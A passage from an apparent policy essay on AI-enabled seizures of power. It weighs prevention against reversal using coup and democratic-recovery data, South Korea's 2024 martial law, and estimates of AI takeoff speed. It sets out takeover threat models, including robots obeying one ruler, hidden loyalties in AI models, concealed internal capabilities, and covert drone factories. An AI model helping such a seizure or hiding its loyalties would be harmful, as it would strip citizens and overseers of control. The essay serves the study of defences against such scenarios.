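The standard model also counts losses in money. In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, Cook and Graham consider goods that nothing can replace. A country's freedom is more like these goods than a burgled shop is. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* applies Ehrlich and Becker's distinction to countries that have no insurance market, and reports a tendency to misallocate effort.

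In the case of power grabs, misallocation could arise because one ministry plans safeguards and another body plans recovery. Neither can tell what its own work is worth without knowing how well the other is doing. A ministry that believes r is 0.8 when it is 0.1 will undervalue each point of prevention by a factor of 4.5.

### Choices that cannot be undone

Another branch of economics deals with irreversible decisions. It began with two 1974 papers, one by Claude Henry and the other by Arrow and Fisher, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. According to *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), these papers established that it can be best to delay an all-or-nothing, irreversible choice, even though waiting has disadvantages, if the choice's future benefits are uncertain and the decision-maker may learn more about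 them.

Suppose a government could build a dam worth 10 million dollars in a wild valley. If left wild, the valley will turn out to be worth either nothing or 16 million, with equal probability, which is 8 million on average. If the government had to decide now, it should build the dam. But if it will know the valley's value next year, it can wait, then build the dam if the valley proves worthless and leave it wild otherwise. Waiting brings either 10 million or 16 million, an average of 13 million. Keeping both options open is therefore worth 3 million, and the government should wait unless the delay costs more than that.

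Replacing a police force with robots is like building the dam. Nobody yet knows how reliably such robots would refuse an unlawful order, but better audits and other countries' experience will probably make this clearer. If the robots turn out to obey one man, it may be too late to rehire the police. A government might therefore be right to wait even if robots looked slightly better on today's evidence. But the argument does not justify waiting in every case. An army at war may lose more by waiting than it would gain from better evidence.

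The result is less certain when the choice is a matter of degree, such as what share of the force to automate. Earlier economists concluded that it often fails in such cases, but Narain and colleagues argue that it holds widely and that the two real exceptions they examine are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reaches a similar conclusion but finds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

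Preventive measures can be irreversible too, so irreversibility does not always favour prevention. The most extreme example is a state that develops superintelligent AI first and uses it to shut down every other AI programme by force. This would stop foreign rivals and private plotters from using advanced AI to take power, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that it would also make the first state's dominance permanent. It would not remove the danger from insiders either, since whoever controlled the system could stage a "snap coup".

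The model gives a rough limit on how much of this risk a country should accept. In the first country, halving f reduces the chance of permanent loss from 4.5% to 2.25%. If the measure that halves f has more than about a 2.3% chance of giving somebody permanent control by another route, the country is safer without it. The risk from keeping logs of how people use AI models is well below this limit. The risk from a single national AI project or a permanent system for monitoring all private computing might be above it, and the people proposing either one would be poorly placed to judge.

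*Existential security* (2023) criticises writing about threats to humanity for a related habit of treating protection as obviously good and preferring order to messier possibilities without saying so. A person who already fears a coup will easily see emergency powers as a safeguard, although somebody may use them to carry one out.

The usual precaution is to make a drastic measure temporary, so that a country can drop it once it knows more. This conflicts with the fragility argument, because a safeguard that is easy to withdraw can also be withdrawn for bad reasons. The conflict is less severe if the right people hold the power to withdraw the safeguard. For example, if the legislature can repeal a rule only with the opposition's votes, the country can still reverse it, but a head of government cannot remove it alone.

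## What past coups and democratic recoveries show

The model's failure and reversal rates were invented. Political scientists have measured some real rates, though never for a power grab that relied on AI. About half of all coup attempts fail within a week. When a democracy declines more gradually, its defenders have seldom stopped the decline before democracy broke down, but they have restored democracy within a few years about half the time.

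### Coups that fail in the first week

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, introduced a list of coups that they still update. They count illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive, and code an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, an analysis of these data, reports 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and announced substantial revisions, so the total will change.

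Another list, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, covers 1945 to 2023 and contains 443 successful coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies. About 56% of the attempted coups succeeded, or 44% if the conspiracies count as failures.

These rates cover only the seizure of power. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so a junta that collapses on the eighth day still counts as a success. In a failed coup, guards may have stopped the plotters at the palace gate, or a general strike may have driven them out on the fifth day. The figures therefore combine prevention with very fast reversal.

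They also cover only plotters who thought they had a chance. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that nobody stages a coup without some assurance of success, so it doesn't follow that half of all would-be usurpers could take power. For the same reason, AI might make coups much easier without raising the success rate. If plotters go ahead whenever their odds look better than even, better tools would mainly lead to more attempts, by people who previously would not have tried.

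Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes a head of government who breaks the law to extend his own power, because he unseats nobody. It would exclude both the robot seizure in the opening scenario and the martial law that South Korea's president declared in 2024.

### Democracies that break down and recover

The best data on leaders who take power from inside come from V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries' electoral democracy each year from 0 to 1. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) uses these scores to find every substantial decline, meaning a total fall of at least 0.1, that began in a democracy between 1900 and 2019. It counts a democracy as having broken down if the country becomes a closed autocracy, or if it becomes an autocracy that still has elections and then either holds one or stays that way for five years.

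Democracies rarely began to decline. Boese and colleagues found 96 declines in 4,374 country-years, or about one for every 46 years that a democracy was at risk. But of the 84 declines that had ended by 2019, only 19 (23%) stopped before democracy broke down.

Democracies with strong courts and long experience of democracy were less likely to decline and more likely to survive a decline. Richer democracies were also less likely to decline, but no more likely to survive if they did. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, likewise credits economic development with keeping democracies stable. That is encouraging for prevention, but it also means that few rich democracies have ever had to reverse a seizure of power. The claim that a seizure could be permanent is strongest for the United States, which has no close precedent for one.

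Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, studied what happened after a breakdown, which Boese and colleagues did not. They looked for declines that led to a recovery soon afterwards, for example because citizens mobilised or the ruler blundered. V-Dem now calls these episodes U-turns. Its 2025 policy brief *U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience*, by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg, gives figures for democracies from 1900 to 2023. Only 11% of declines stopped before breakdown, while 46% led to a breakdown that the country then reversed. In successful cases, the decline halted about four years after it began and the country recovered after about six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has returned to its previous level after a decline lasting more than ten years.

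These figures give the model an f of about 0.89 and an r of about 0.52. At those values, raising the chance of reversal by one percentage point would reduce the chance of permanent loss almost twice as much as raising the chance of prevention by one point. But this f is too high, because the data include only attempts that had already done serious damage. If an equal number of attempts failed before that stage, f would be about 0.45, and the two increases would help about equally.

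### Why researchers disagree about recovery

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, consider this picture dangerously optimistic. They checked whether countries that returned to democracy through a U-turn stayed at that level for at least five years. Before 1994, 81.8% did. Since then, only Mali and Malawi have, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

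Part of the disagreement is about which episodes to include. In the 2025 version of the U-turn study, 52% of all declines since 1900 became U-turns, and 73% of those in the last 30 years did. Those figures include autocracies that became harsher and then relaxed. Bianchi and colleagues point out that 36 of the 68 U-turns in an earlier version began and ended without democracy. Their objection does not affect the 46% figure, which covers only declines that began in democracies.

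The rest is mostly about time, because V-Dem measures whether a country recovered, while Bianchi and colleagues measure whether the recovery lasted. Their test is strict. A country fails if its score drops by more than 0.05 within five years, even if it is still a democracy. Their data end in 2022, and although they excluded five recoveries completed that year, any others completed from 2018 onwards were also tracked for less than five years. They report 10.5% for the period since 1994, which does not match their count of 21 recoveries, since two out of 21 is 9.5%. These problems make the exact size of the fall uncertain, but the contrast with the earlier period is large enough to take seriously.

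The studies also differ on how many declines stopped short of breakdown. Boese and colleagues count 19, while the V-Dem brief lists nine over almost the same period. Nord and colleagues classify some of these declines as U-turns, which probably explains part of the gap. In five of the 44 U-turns that began in democracies, democracy never broke down.

Short-lived recoveries matter because each new decline gives someone another opportunity to make their rule permanent. If each decline had a one in five chance of leading to permanent rule, the chance over three declines would be 49%.

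Bianchi and colleagues partly blame what defeated rulers leave behind. In Poland, the Law and Justice party had filled the constitutional court with loyalists, who then obstructed the government that took over in 2023. New leaders also tend to keep the powers they inherit. Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, whose predecessor had imprisoned him, promised reform but later stopped opposition parties from organising. A government that replaced an AI-enabled usurper would inherit his surveillance system and obedient robots, and might be tempted to keep them. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that countries should strengthen courts, electoral systems and public broadcasters before a crisis, which is an argument for prevention.

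### South Korea's martial law of December 2024

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol faced an opposition-controlled legislature. In December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years in prison for ordering drone flights into North Korea. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that he meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) dates the operation to around October 2024, two months before he declared martial law. His lawyers said the flights were a response to balloons carrying rubbish from the North.

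South Korean law required a Cabinet meeting before any declaration of martial law. On the evening of 3 December, Yoon told six ministers of his plan and summoned six more to reach a quorum. According to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*, he began the meeting once four of those six had arrived, and he never notified the other seven members. Several participants later testified that he had simply informed them of his decision.

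| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10:30 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| About 11 p.m. | A military decree bans political activity, including the National Assembly's, and puts the media under military control |
| Shortly before midnight | Special forces land at the Assembly by helicopter |
| About 12:30 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the building, where staff have barricaded the corridors |
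| About 1 a.m. | 190 of the 300 legislators vote unanimously to end martial law |
| About 4:30 a.m. | The Cabinet lifts it |

South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of all legislators demands it, so the legislators needed 151 votes. Police were guarding the gates, and some legislators climbed the fence. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey to the Assembly and asked people to come, and thousands did. An officer of the capital's defence command, who did not know the purpose of the flight, delayed the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes. Senior officers later testified that they had disobeyed orders to drag legislators out. In its April 2025 ruling, the Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police.

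The vote ended martial law, but Yoon was still president. A first attempt to impeach him failed on 7 December because most of his party boycotted the vote. A second succeeded on 14 December and suspended him from office. In early January, presidential guards and a barricade of vehicles blocked investigators who had come to detain him. The Associated Press's *South Korean court sentences ex-President Yoon to 7 years* (2026) quotes a judge as saying that Yoon had used the guards "like a private army". Investigators detained him later that month, the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April, and Lee won the presidency in June.

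In February 2026 a district court gave Yoon a life sentence for leading an insurrection. Yoon, who says he only wanted to warn the opposition, has appealed. The appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). Another conviction, which carries seven years in prison for bypassing the Cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest, is already final, according to Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Courts have also convicted members of his government, including the prime minister, who received 15 years, according to ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026).

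The safeguard that was meant to work before Yoon declared martial law failed completely. He staged something that looked like a Cabinet meeting, and nobody had the power to check it before he went on television. The prospect of prison did not deter him either. The Assembly's vote then cancelled a decree already in force, under a rule written for cases where the earlier checks fail. Technically the vote was also prevention, because it stopped Yoon before he had completed his seizure of power. Removing him from office took another four months.

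According to V-Dem's brief, legislatures can do very little to halt a democratic decline once it has started. South Korea's legislature was able to stop Yoon because he acted suddenly, the opposition had a majority, and a single vote was enough to lift martial law. A leader who weakened the Assembly gradually over five years would not have given it a chance to stop him with one vote.

### Whether the same defences would work against machines

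No usurper has yet commanded an automated force, so nobody can test these defences directly. The table gives a rough judgement of each, based on how it worked in Seoul.

| Defence | Against automated forces | Against automated administration | Against exclusive access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant soldiers | Lost, unless the machines refuse | Mostly intact | Weaker |
| Legislators able to meet | Much weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
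| Live reporting | Mostly intact | Much weaker | Weaker |
| Crowds | Much weaker | Weaker | Mostly intact |
| Courts | Much weaker | Much weaker | Weaker |

Robots would have hesitated only if somebody had designed them to. Training them to refuse unlawful orders might not have been enough, because a South Korean president may lawfully declare martial law and Yoon appeared to have consulted his Cabinet. A robot at the gate would have had minutes to decide whether the decree was valid. A rule that military machines must never obstruct the legislature, whatever decree is in force, would have been much easier to apply. A ruler with the best AI could still mislead any remaining human soldiers, for instance with convincing reports that the Assembly had surrendered.

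The legislators had little time to spare. If the 190 who voted had arrived at a steady rate, the 151st would have got in about two hours after the declaration, half an hour before the vote. Robot troops already stationed in the capital could have closed the building within minutes. An automated administration could also have cancelled the legislators' passes, cut off their phones and told the police where they were. Yoon made it easier for the legislators by announcing martial law before his special forces had reached the Assembly, a mistake a good AI adviser would probably have caught. A law letting legislators vote from anywhere would help, as long as the ruler did not control the network they used.

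The decree put the media under military control, but nobody enforced it in time, and Lee needed only a phone to reach the public. Robots would make little difference to this, but automatic blocking of accounts and mobile networks would matter a great deal, because an administration could then censor without waiting for an officer to reach the newsroom. A ruler with better AI than anyone else could also fill the remaining channels with forged video of legislators giving up. According to The Korea Herald, Yoon's staff tried a simpler deception, writing press guidance on his orders that claimed he had allowed legislators to vote. The appeals court ruled in April 2026 that officials need not follow unlawful instructions of this sort.

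Crowds protected the Assembly largely because soldiers did not want to hurt them. Replacing soldiers with robots would remove that restraint, although the robots of 2026 could hardly clear a crowd without killing people. A ruler might still hesitate to order a massacre on live television, so a crowd would offer some protection against today's robots. People would be less willing to come if they expected to be identified automatically and lose their jobs or bank accounts the next morning. In the days after martial law, demonstrators also pressed legislators to impeach Yoon. Such pressure would still work under automation as long as legislators had to win elections.

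The courts' rulings took effect because other people obeyed them. When the Assembly suspended Yoon, officials and generals began taking orders from an acting president. Many of the presidential guards stood aside when investigators returned in mid-January. If the residence had been guarded by robots that accepted only Yoon's orders, investigators could not have carried out the warrant. In an automated administration, a suspended president might keep his passwords and command codes, and the ministries' systems would continue to carry out his orders. A country could reduce this risk by having those codes expire automatically when the legislature suspends a president, though whoever controlled the mechanism could abuse it.

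Every defence in the table except live reporting depended heavily on soldiers, police or guards who were reluctant to use force. Replacing those people with obedient machines would weaken all four of these defences.

### Slower recoveries

Most recoveries took years, and few resembled the overnight reversal in Seoul. V-Dem's brief credits independent courts, fair elections, united oppositions and mass protest, with some help from abroad. Election integrity mattered in almost half of the U-turns back toward democracy between 2000 and 2023. Voters also ended some declines before democracy broke down, as in Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2023.

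Robots do not win a ruler votes, but they could threaten this route indirectly, because a ruler who can govern without his citizens' cooperation has less reason to hold an election he might lose. If he does hold one, exclusive access to AI could improve his campaign or help him spread disinformation. Brazil's electoral authority and civic groups worked hard to counter disinformation in 2022, and they would struggle to do so if only the government had the best AI.

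Autocrats have also helped their opponents by making mistakes. Some ruined the economy or tolerated corruption at the top, and a few called referendums because they overestimated their popularity. Good AI advice could prevent many of these errors, though it might not help a ruler who has trained his advisers, human or AI, to agree with him.

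## How the speed of AI progress changes the answer

Most of the recoveries in V-Dem's data took years. Whether a country would have that long after an AI-enabled power grab depends on how quickly the ruler can replace the people he needs with AI and robots, and therefore on how quickly those technologies improve.

Opponents can reverse a power grab only if they act before the ruler is entrenched. If a strike or an embargo takes nine months to organise and take effect, a ruler who can replace his engineers and police with AI in six months will outlast it.

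### Why a fast takeoff hurts both prevention and reversal

Technology can speed up much more than people can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project would have begun three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Decision-makers would have had a tenth of the time to respond to each event. If engineers need six weeks to organise a strike against a ruler, and technology is advancing ten times as fast as today, the ruler gains 60 weeks of progress at today's pace before the strike begins. AI could help the strikers plan, but they would still have to persuade one another to take the risk.

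Fast progress makes prevention harder too. A law that takes two years to pass may describe AI systems that are no longer used, and an audit that finds hidden loyalties in one generation of models may miss them in the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that institutions might lag behind a rapid acceleration, and that the acceleration might give political elites a temporary surge of actual power, which they could use to capture those institutions.

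If capability doubles at a steady rate, a delay leaves somebody behind by a factor of 2^(delay ÷ doubling time). The table applies this formula to three delays.

| Delay | Gap if capability doubles every four months | Gap if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| A rival developer is four months behind | 2 | 16 |
| A legislature in exile uses a model it stored a year ago | 8 | 4,096 |
| Legislators drafted a law two years ago | 64 | About 17 million |

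A lag between the leader and its rivals that hardly matters at one speed of AI progress could be decisive at another. How closely rivals actually follow the leader is a separate question.

In the earlier calculation, a fast takeoff raises f, the chance that safeguards fail, and lowers r, the chance of reversal. Suppose both are 0.5 in a slow takeoff, while in a fast one f is 0.8 and r is 0.1. The chance that an attempt ends in permanent rule rises from 25% to 72%. In the slow takeoff, lowering f by a percentage point does as much good as raising r by a point. In the fast one, it does only about 1.1 times as much good. On these numbers, speed makes power grabs far more dangerous but does little to settle whether the next dollar should go to prevention or reversibility.

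Speed has more effect on how difficult each approach is. Almost nothing can raise r by much if opponents have only weeks. But safeguards already in place have less time to erode. An approval rule that must last one year faces fewer elections, budget rounds and changes of minister than one that must last twenty. The fragility argument is therefore weaker in a fast takeoff if the country adopted its safeguards beforehand.

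### Capability is not power

A model that is 16 times as capable by some measure does not make its owner 16 times as powerful. A ruler still needs robots to hold a city, and somebody has to build them.

Suppose a leader who seizes power needs 20,000 robots to replace the capital's police and garrison, and his factories make 500 a month. That would take 40 months at a constant rate, about 21 if output doubles every year, and about eight if it doubles every two months. Better AI shortens his dependence on human police only if it speeds up the factories or lets him use robots that already exist. Even eight months would be long enough for a removal as quick as South Korea's, which took four months, but much too short for a typical democratic recovery.

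Some physical work is hard to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to accelerate mathematics and computer science the most, and to have less effect in fields such as drug development that depend on slow or expensive experiments. New weapons also need testing. In the AXRP interview, Davidson thought that a company might find it too hard to keep secret control of an entire automated army. A real one would consist of hundreds of AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, and military contractors might notice flaws while reviewing the designs.

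He also described how a group with exclusive access to superintelligent AI could bypass the army. It could set up a few automated factories, perhaps under cover of a military research project, and quickly build drones good enough to take the country. This would need little physical infrastructure, but the scenario relies on far stronger claims about what such AI could invent.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms might lead to superintelligence within months. Other loops could also transform society, but might take five to 20 years. If that is right, a ruler could get advice from a superintelligent AI long before he has an army of machines.

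### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the time horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

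The recent values are unreliable. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which equals about 15 months of progress at the usual rate. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to measure the model precisely, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

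Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while beyond that difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means AI progress could have accelerated after the 30-minute mark even if the doubling time stayed constant.

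METR released an update on 20 November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where a task needs judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning a seizure of power takes judgement as well as coding ability, so these results are mildly reassuring about how soon AI could do it.

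Data from real work show less dramatic AI progress than benchmarks do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks there than popular forecasts imply. From June to October, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short period, and Naam has almost no comparable data from Anthropic. But his evidence is more relevant here than benchmark results, because running a ministry looks more like messy office work than like a benchmark.

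Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. Its September 2026 figures show the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress has been rapid and fairly steady, without yet showing the sharp upward bend that a fast takeoff would produce.

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. In a heavily redacted November study mentioned by Newsroom America, METR claims that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

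A smaller and more open test gave a weaker result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that people spend roughly $2,500 of labour on each further 1% of speed. It then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The best two improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, and METR found that two older models had made no real progress. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

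### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

A fast takeoff in software requires AI to speed up AI research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or chips. Their condition, with their rough estimates, is

1 × g × 6.5 > 1

The 1 is the return to research, meaning efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. The variable g is the proportional increase in research productivity from one extra point on Epoch's index. The 6.5 is the number of index points AI gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The condition holds if g is above roughly 15%.

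Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still unclear. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, so the true gain per point may be lower.

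For example, suppose algorithms become three times as efficient, which has taken about a year. The index rises by about seven points, and at 9% a point this multiplies research effort by about 1.85. But in the model, researchers need three times the effort to keep progress at the same rate, because the remaining improvements are harder to find, so progress would slow without more people or chips.

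That estimate is an average over about two years, and the gain per point seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

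They describe several reasons an acceleration might not last. AI might speed up only part of the work. If training a model involves two processes that each use 50 hours of computing, speeding up one tenfold cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and no further improvement to that process can bring the total below 50. Better algorithms may also need more chips before they are useful. In an extreme version, capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. With 10 units of computing power, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 20 adds nothing.

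Politics can also restrict chips. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a limit missing from earlier models. AI capability could approach infinity in a finite time only if the time needed for each cycle of the feedback loop quickly shrank to almost zero. That could not happen if every new AI model needed at least a month of training and testing. Progress could still be faster than exponential, though, which might be fast enough for someone to seize power.

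### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Foreign governments can help reverse a seizure of power because the ruler cannot replace them with machines. They might lose that leverage if the ruler's economy grew far larger than theirs. Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative.

Economies have mostly grown exponentially, so a country twice as large as its neighbour stays twice as large if both grow at the same rate. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots do all the work, because a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Most economists do not expect such a large acceleration. He models it as

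Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the pace. A country's growth rate is then k times its current output, so larger economies grow faster. If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, they first grow at 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years the leader is six times as large, and after 49 years it is 51 times as large. The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe a limited period.

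Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and the countries with the other three quarters could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can safely stop trading with the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution.

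No country is self-sufficient, either. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking equipment. But if a break in trade temporarily cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so, and threatening a break might win it favourable terms.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the strongest objection is that followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1 did with American training methods. People who buy a robot can also take it apart to learn how to copy it. And American AI companies would profit by helping foreigners build the new machines, because most of the world's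 factories and workers are outside the United States.

A coup would make that effort more likely. Today, American companies would lobby against a ban on profitable exports, and many citizens would object to impoverishing other democracies. A small group with an obedient AI workforce could ignore both.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that copying would also become harder, because if AI systems did all the research, no human employee would know the secrets and there would be nobody to bribe. The commenter thinks a head start of years would certainly be enough, and one of months might be, as long as other countries neither attacked nor imposed a very strict embargo.

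That condition matters a great deal after a seizure of power. Other countries would have the most influence over the new ruler at the start, because he would still need foreign chips, machines and minerals while he built up his country's industry. If they spent several years waiting to see how he behaved, they might have little influence left.

### Three speeds, three answers

Software and industry can speed up separately, which gives three main cases.

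| Case | What limits the ruler | Likely reversal window | Position it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI, robots and factories | Years | Reversal |
| Fast in software only | Robots and factories | Many months to years | Measures that serve both aims |
| Fast in software and industry | Very little | Weeks to months | Prevention |

If AI progress is slow, a new ruler depends on engineers and police for years, and opponents have time to learn from failed strikes and try again. Safeguards must also survive a long period of political pressure, which makes them less worthwhile. The main danger is that the country gradually automates the jobs of the people who could refuse orders. Even in a slow takeoff, the ruler could hold on until better technology arrives and so reach lock-in escape velocity.

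If progress speeds up only in software, the ruler can quickly replace analysts, censors and many officials, but he still needs people to repair power lines and police the streets. That favours measures that both help prevent a power grab and keep it reversible, such as keeping human police. A copy of a model stored abroad for the legislature would soon be too outdated to be of much use. Software progress may also speed up unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to become self-sustaining first in tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, so a plotter might get superb AI hacking tools before he got AI that gives good political advice.

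The exception to this case is a country whose army already owns thousands of robots, because a plotter with much better software could take control of them without building any. That country would face the short reversal window of the third case, so it would need to put prevention first. Delaying the purchase of police robots is therefore most valuable before a software takeoff.

When software and industry both speed up, strikes and elections are too slow to reverse a power grab. Prevention therefore comes first, and legislators have to write the rules before the takeoff begins. The only reversal measures likely to help are those that work within days, such as making robots' permissions expire unless several people renew them.

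Governments have to choose before they know whether AI progress will be fast or slow. With the invented failure rates used above, a fast takeoff with a 20% chance of happening would account for about 42% of the total risk of permanent rule. It deserves much more attention than its probability alone suggests, but the slow case would still account for more than half of the risk.

### What would tell the cases apart

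The clearest sign of a software takeoff would be Epoch's index rising faster while the growth in chips stayed the same. Companies could help by measuring how much more research their teams complete with each new model, preferably in randomised trials rather than by asking staff. If the gain stayed above 15% per index point for several releases, the loop in which better models speed up research would probably be sustaining itself. A gain that rose and then fell back would suggest a temporary spurt. The time between model generations also matters, because a very fast takeoff requires it to keep shrinking.

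Work that nobody can check automatically would show whether the acceleration was broad. Signs that it was could include METR's staff starting to use evaluations designed by AI, or AI completing longer tasks inside companies as quickly as it does on benchmarks.

For industry, the most useful figure is how long robot production takes to double. A doubling time of twelve months would leave opponents time to organise, but two months might not. Observers should also watch whether robots can build and repair other robots without human technicians, because technicians can still stop work as long as they are needed.

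## Whether a power grab can be detected in time

Technicians can stop work in protest only if they know about the power grab. In the opening scenario they would have known within hours, because robots had cleared the legislature. They would have known much less about the preceding years, when the head of government was deciding whose orders those robots would obey. The choice between prevention and reversal therefore depends partly on which stages of a power grab people can see.

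### Preparation, seizure and slow accumulation

Preparations for a power grab used to be hard to hide. Forethought observes that building a serious military force takes many people a long time, so somebody would notice a private army and shut it down. But AI and robots could design and manufacture weapons without human staff who might talk. Executives could also conceal how capable their best systems are. When Forethought's report came out in April 2025, companies did not have to publicly disclose what their internal models could do.

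Prevention fails when plotters keep their preparations hidden. Suppose safeguards stop nine out of ten plots that are discovered in time, and none of the rest. If people discover 80% of plots, f, the chance that safeguards fail, is 0.28. If they discover only 20%, f is 0.82. If a seizure has an even chance of being reversed, lowering f by one percentage point does more to prevent a lasting seizure than raising the chance of reversal by one point when f is 0.28, but less when f is 0.82. But better detection is also a form of prevention, since raising the discovery rate by ten points lowers f by nine.

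An open seizure favours reversal, because it gives opponents the common signal they need to act together. A careful plotter would try to keep people unsure, perhaps by saying that the robots had surrounded the legislature to protect its members from a bomb. A day of doubt might be all he needed. A country could agree on a test in advance, for example that the speaker must confirm on two separate channels by the next morning that the legislature is free to meet.

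When a leader accumulates power slowly by legal steps, there may be no plot to expose and no clear moment when everyone knows to act. People won't strike over every new appointment or emergency power. This difficulty favours neither prevention nor reversal, but measures that serve both, such as keeping human police, don't depend on anyone recognising the right moment.

One remedy is for legislators to agree beforehand that certain events will trigger an inquiry or a protest, whatever explanation is given. These events could include a postponed election, a court order that the government has ignored for 30 days, or one person gaining command of more than a tenth of the robots in the capital. A leader can stay just short of these thresholds, but he then has to accumulate power more slowly.

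### Why secret loyalty is the hardest case

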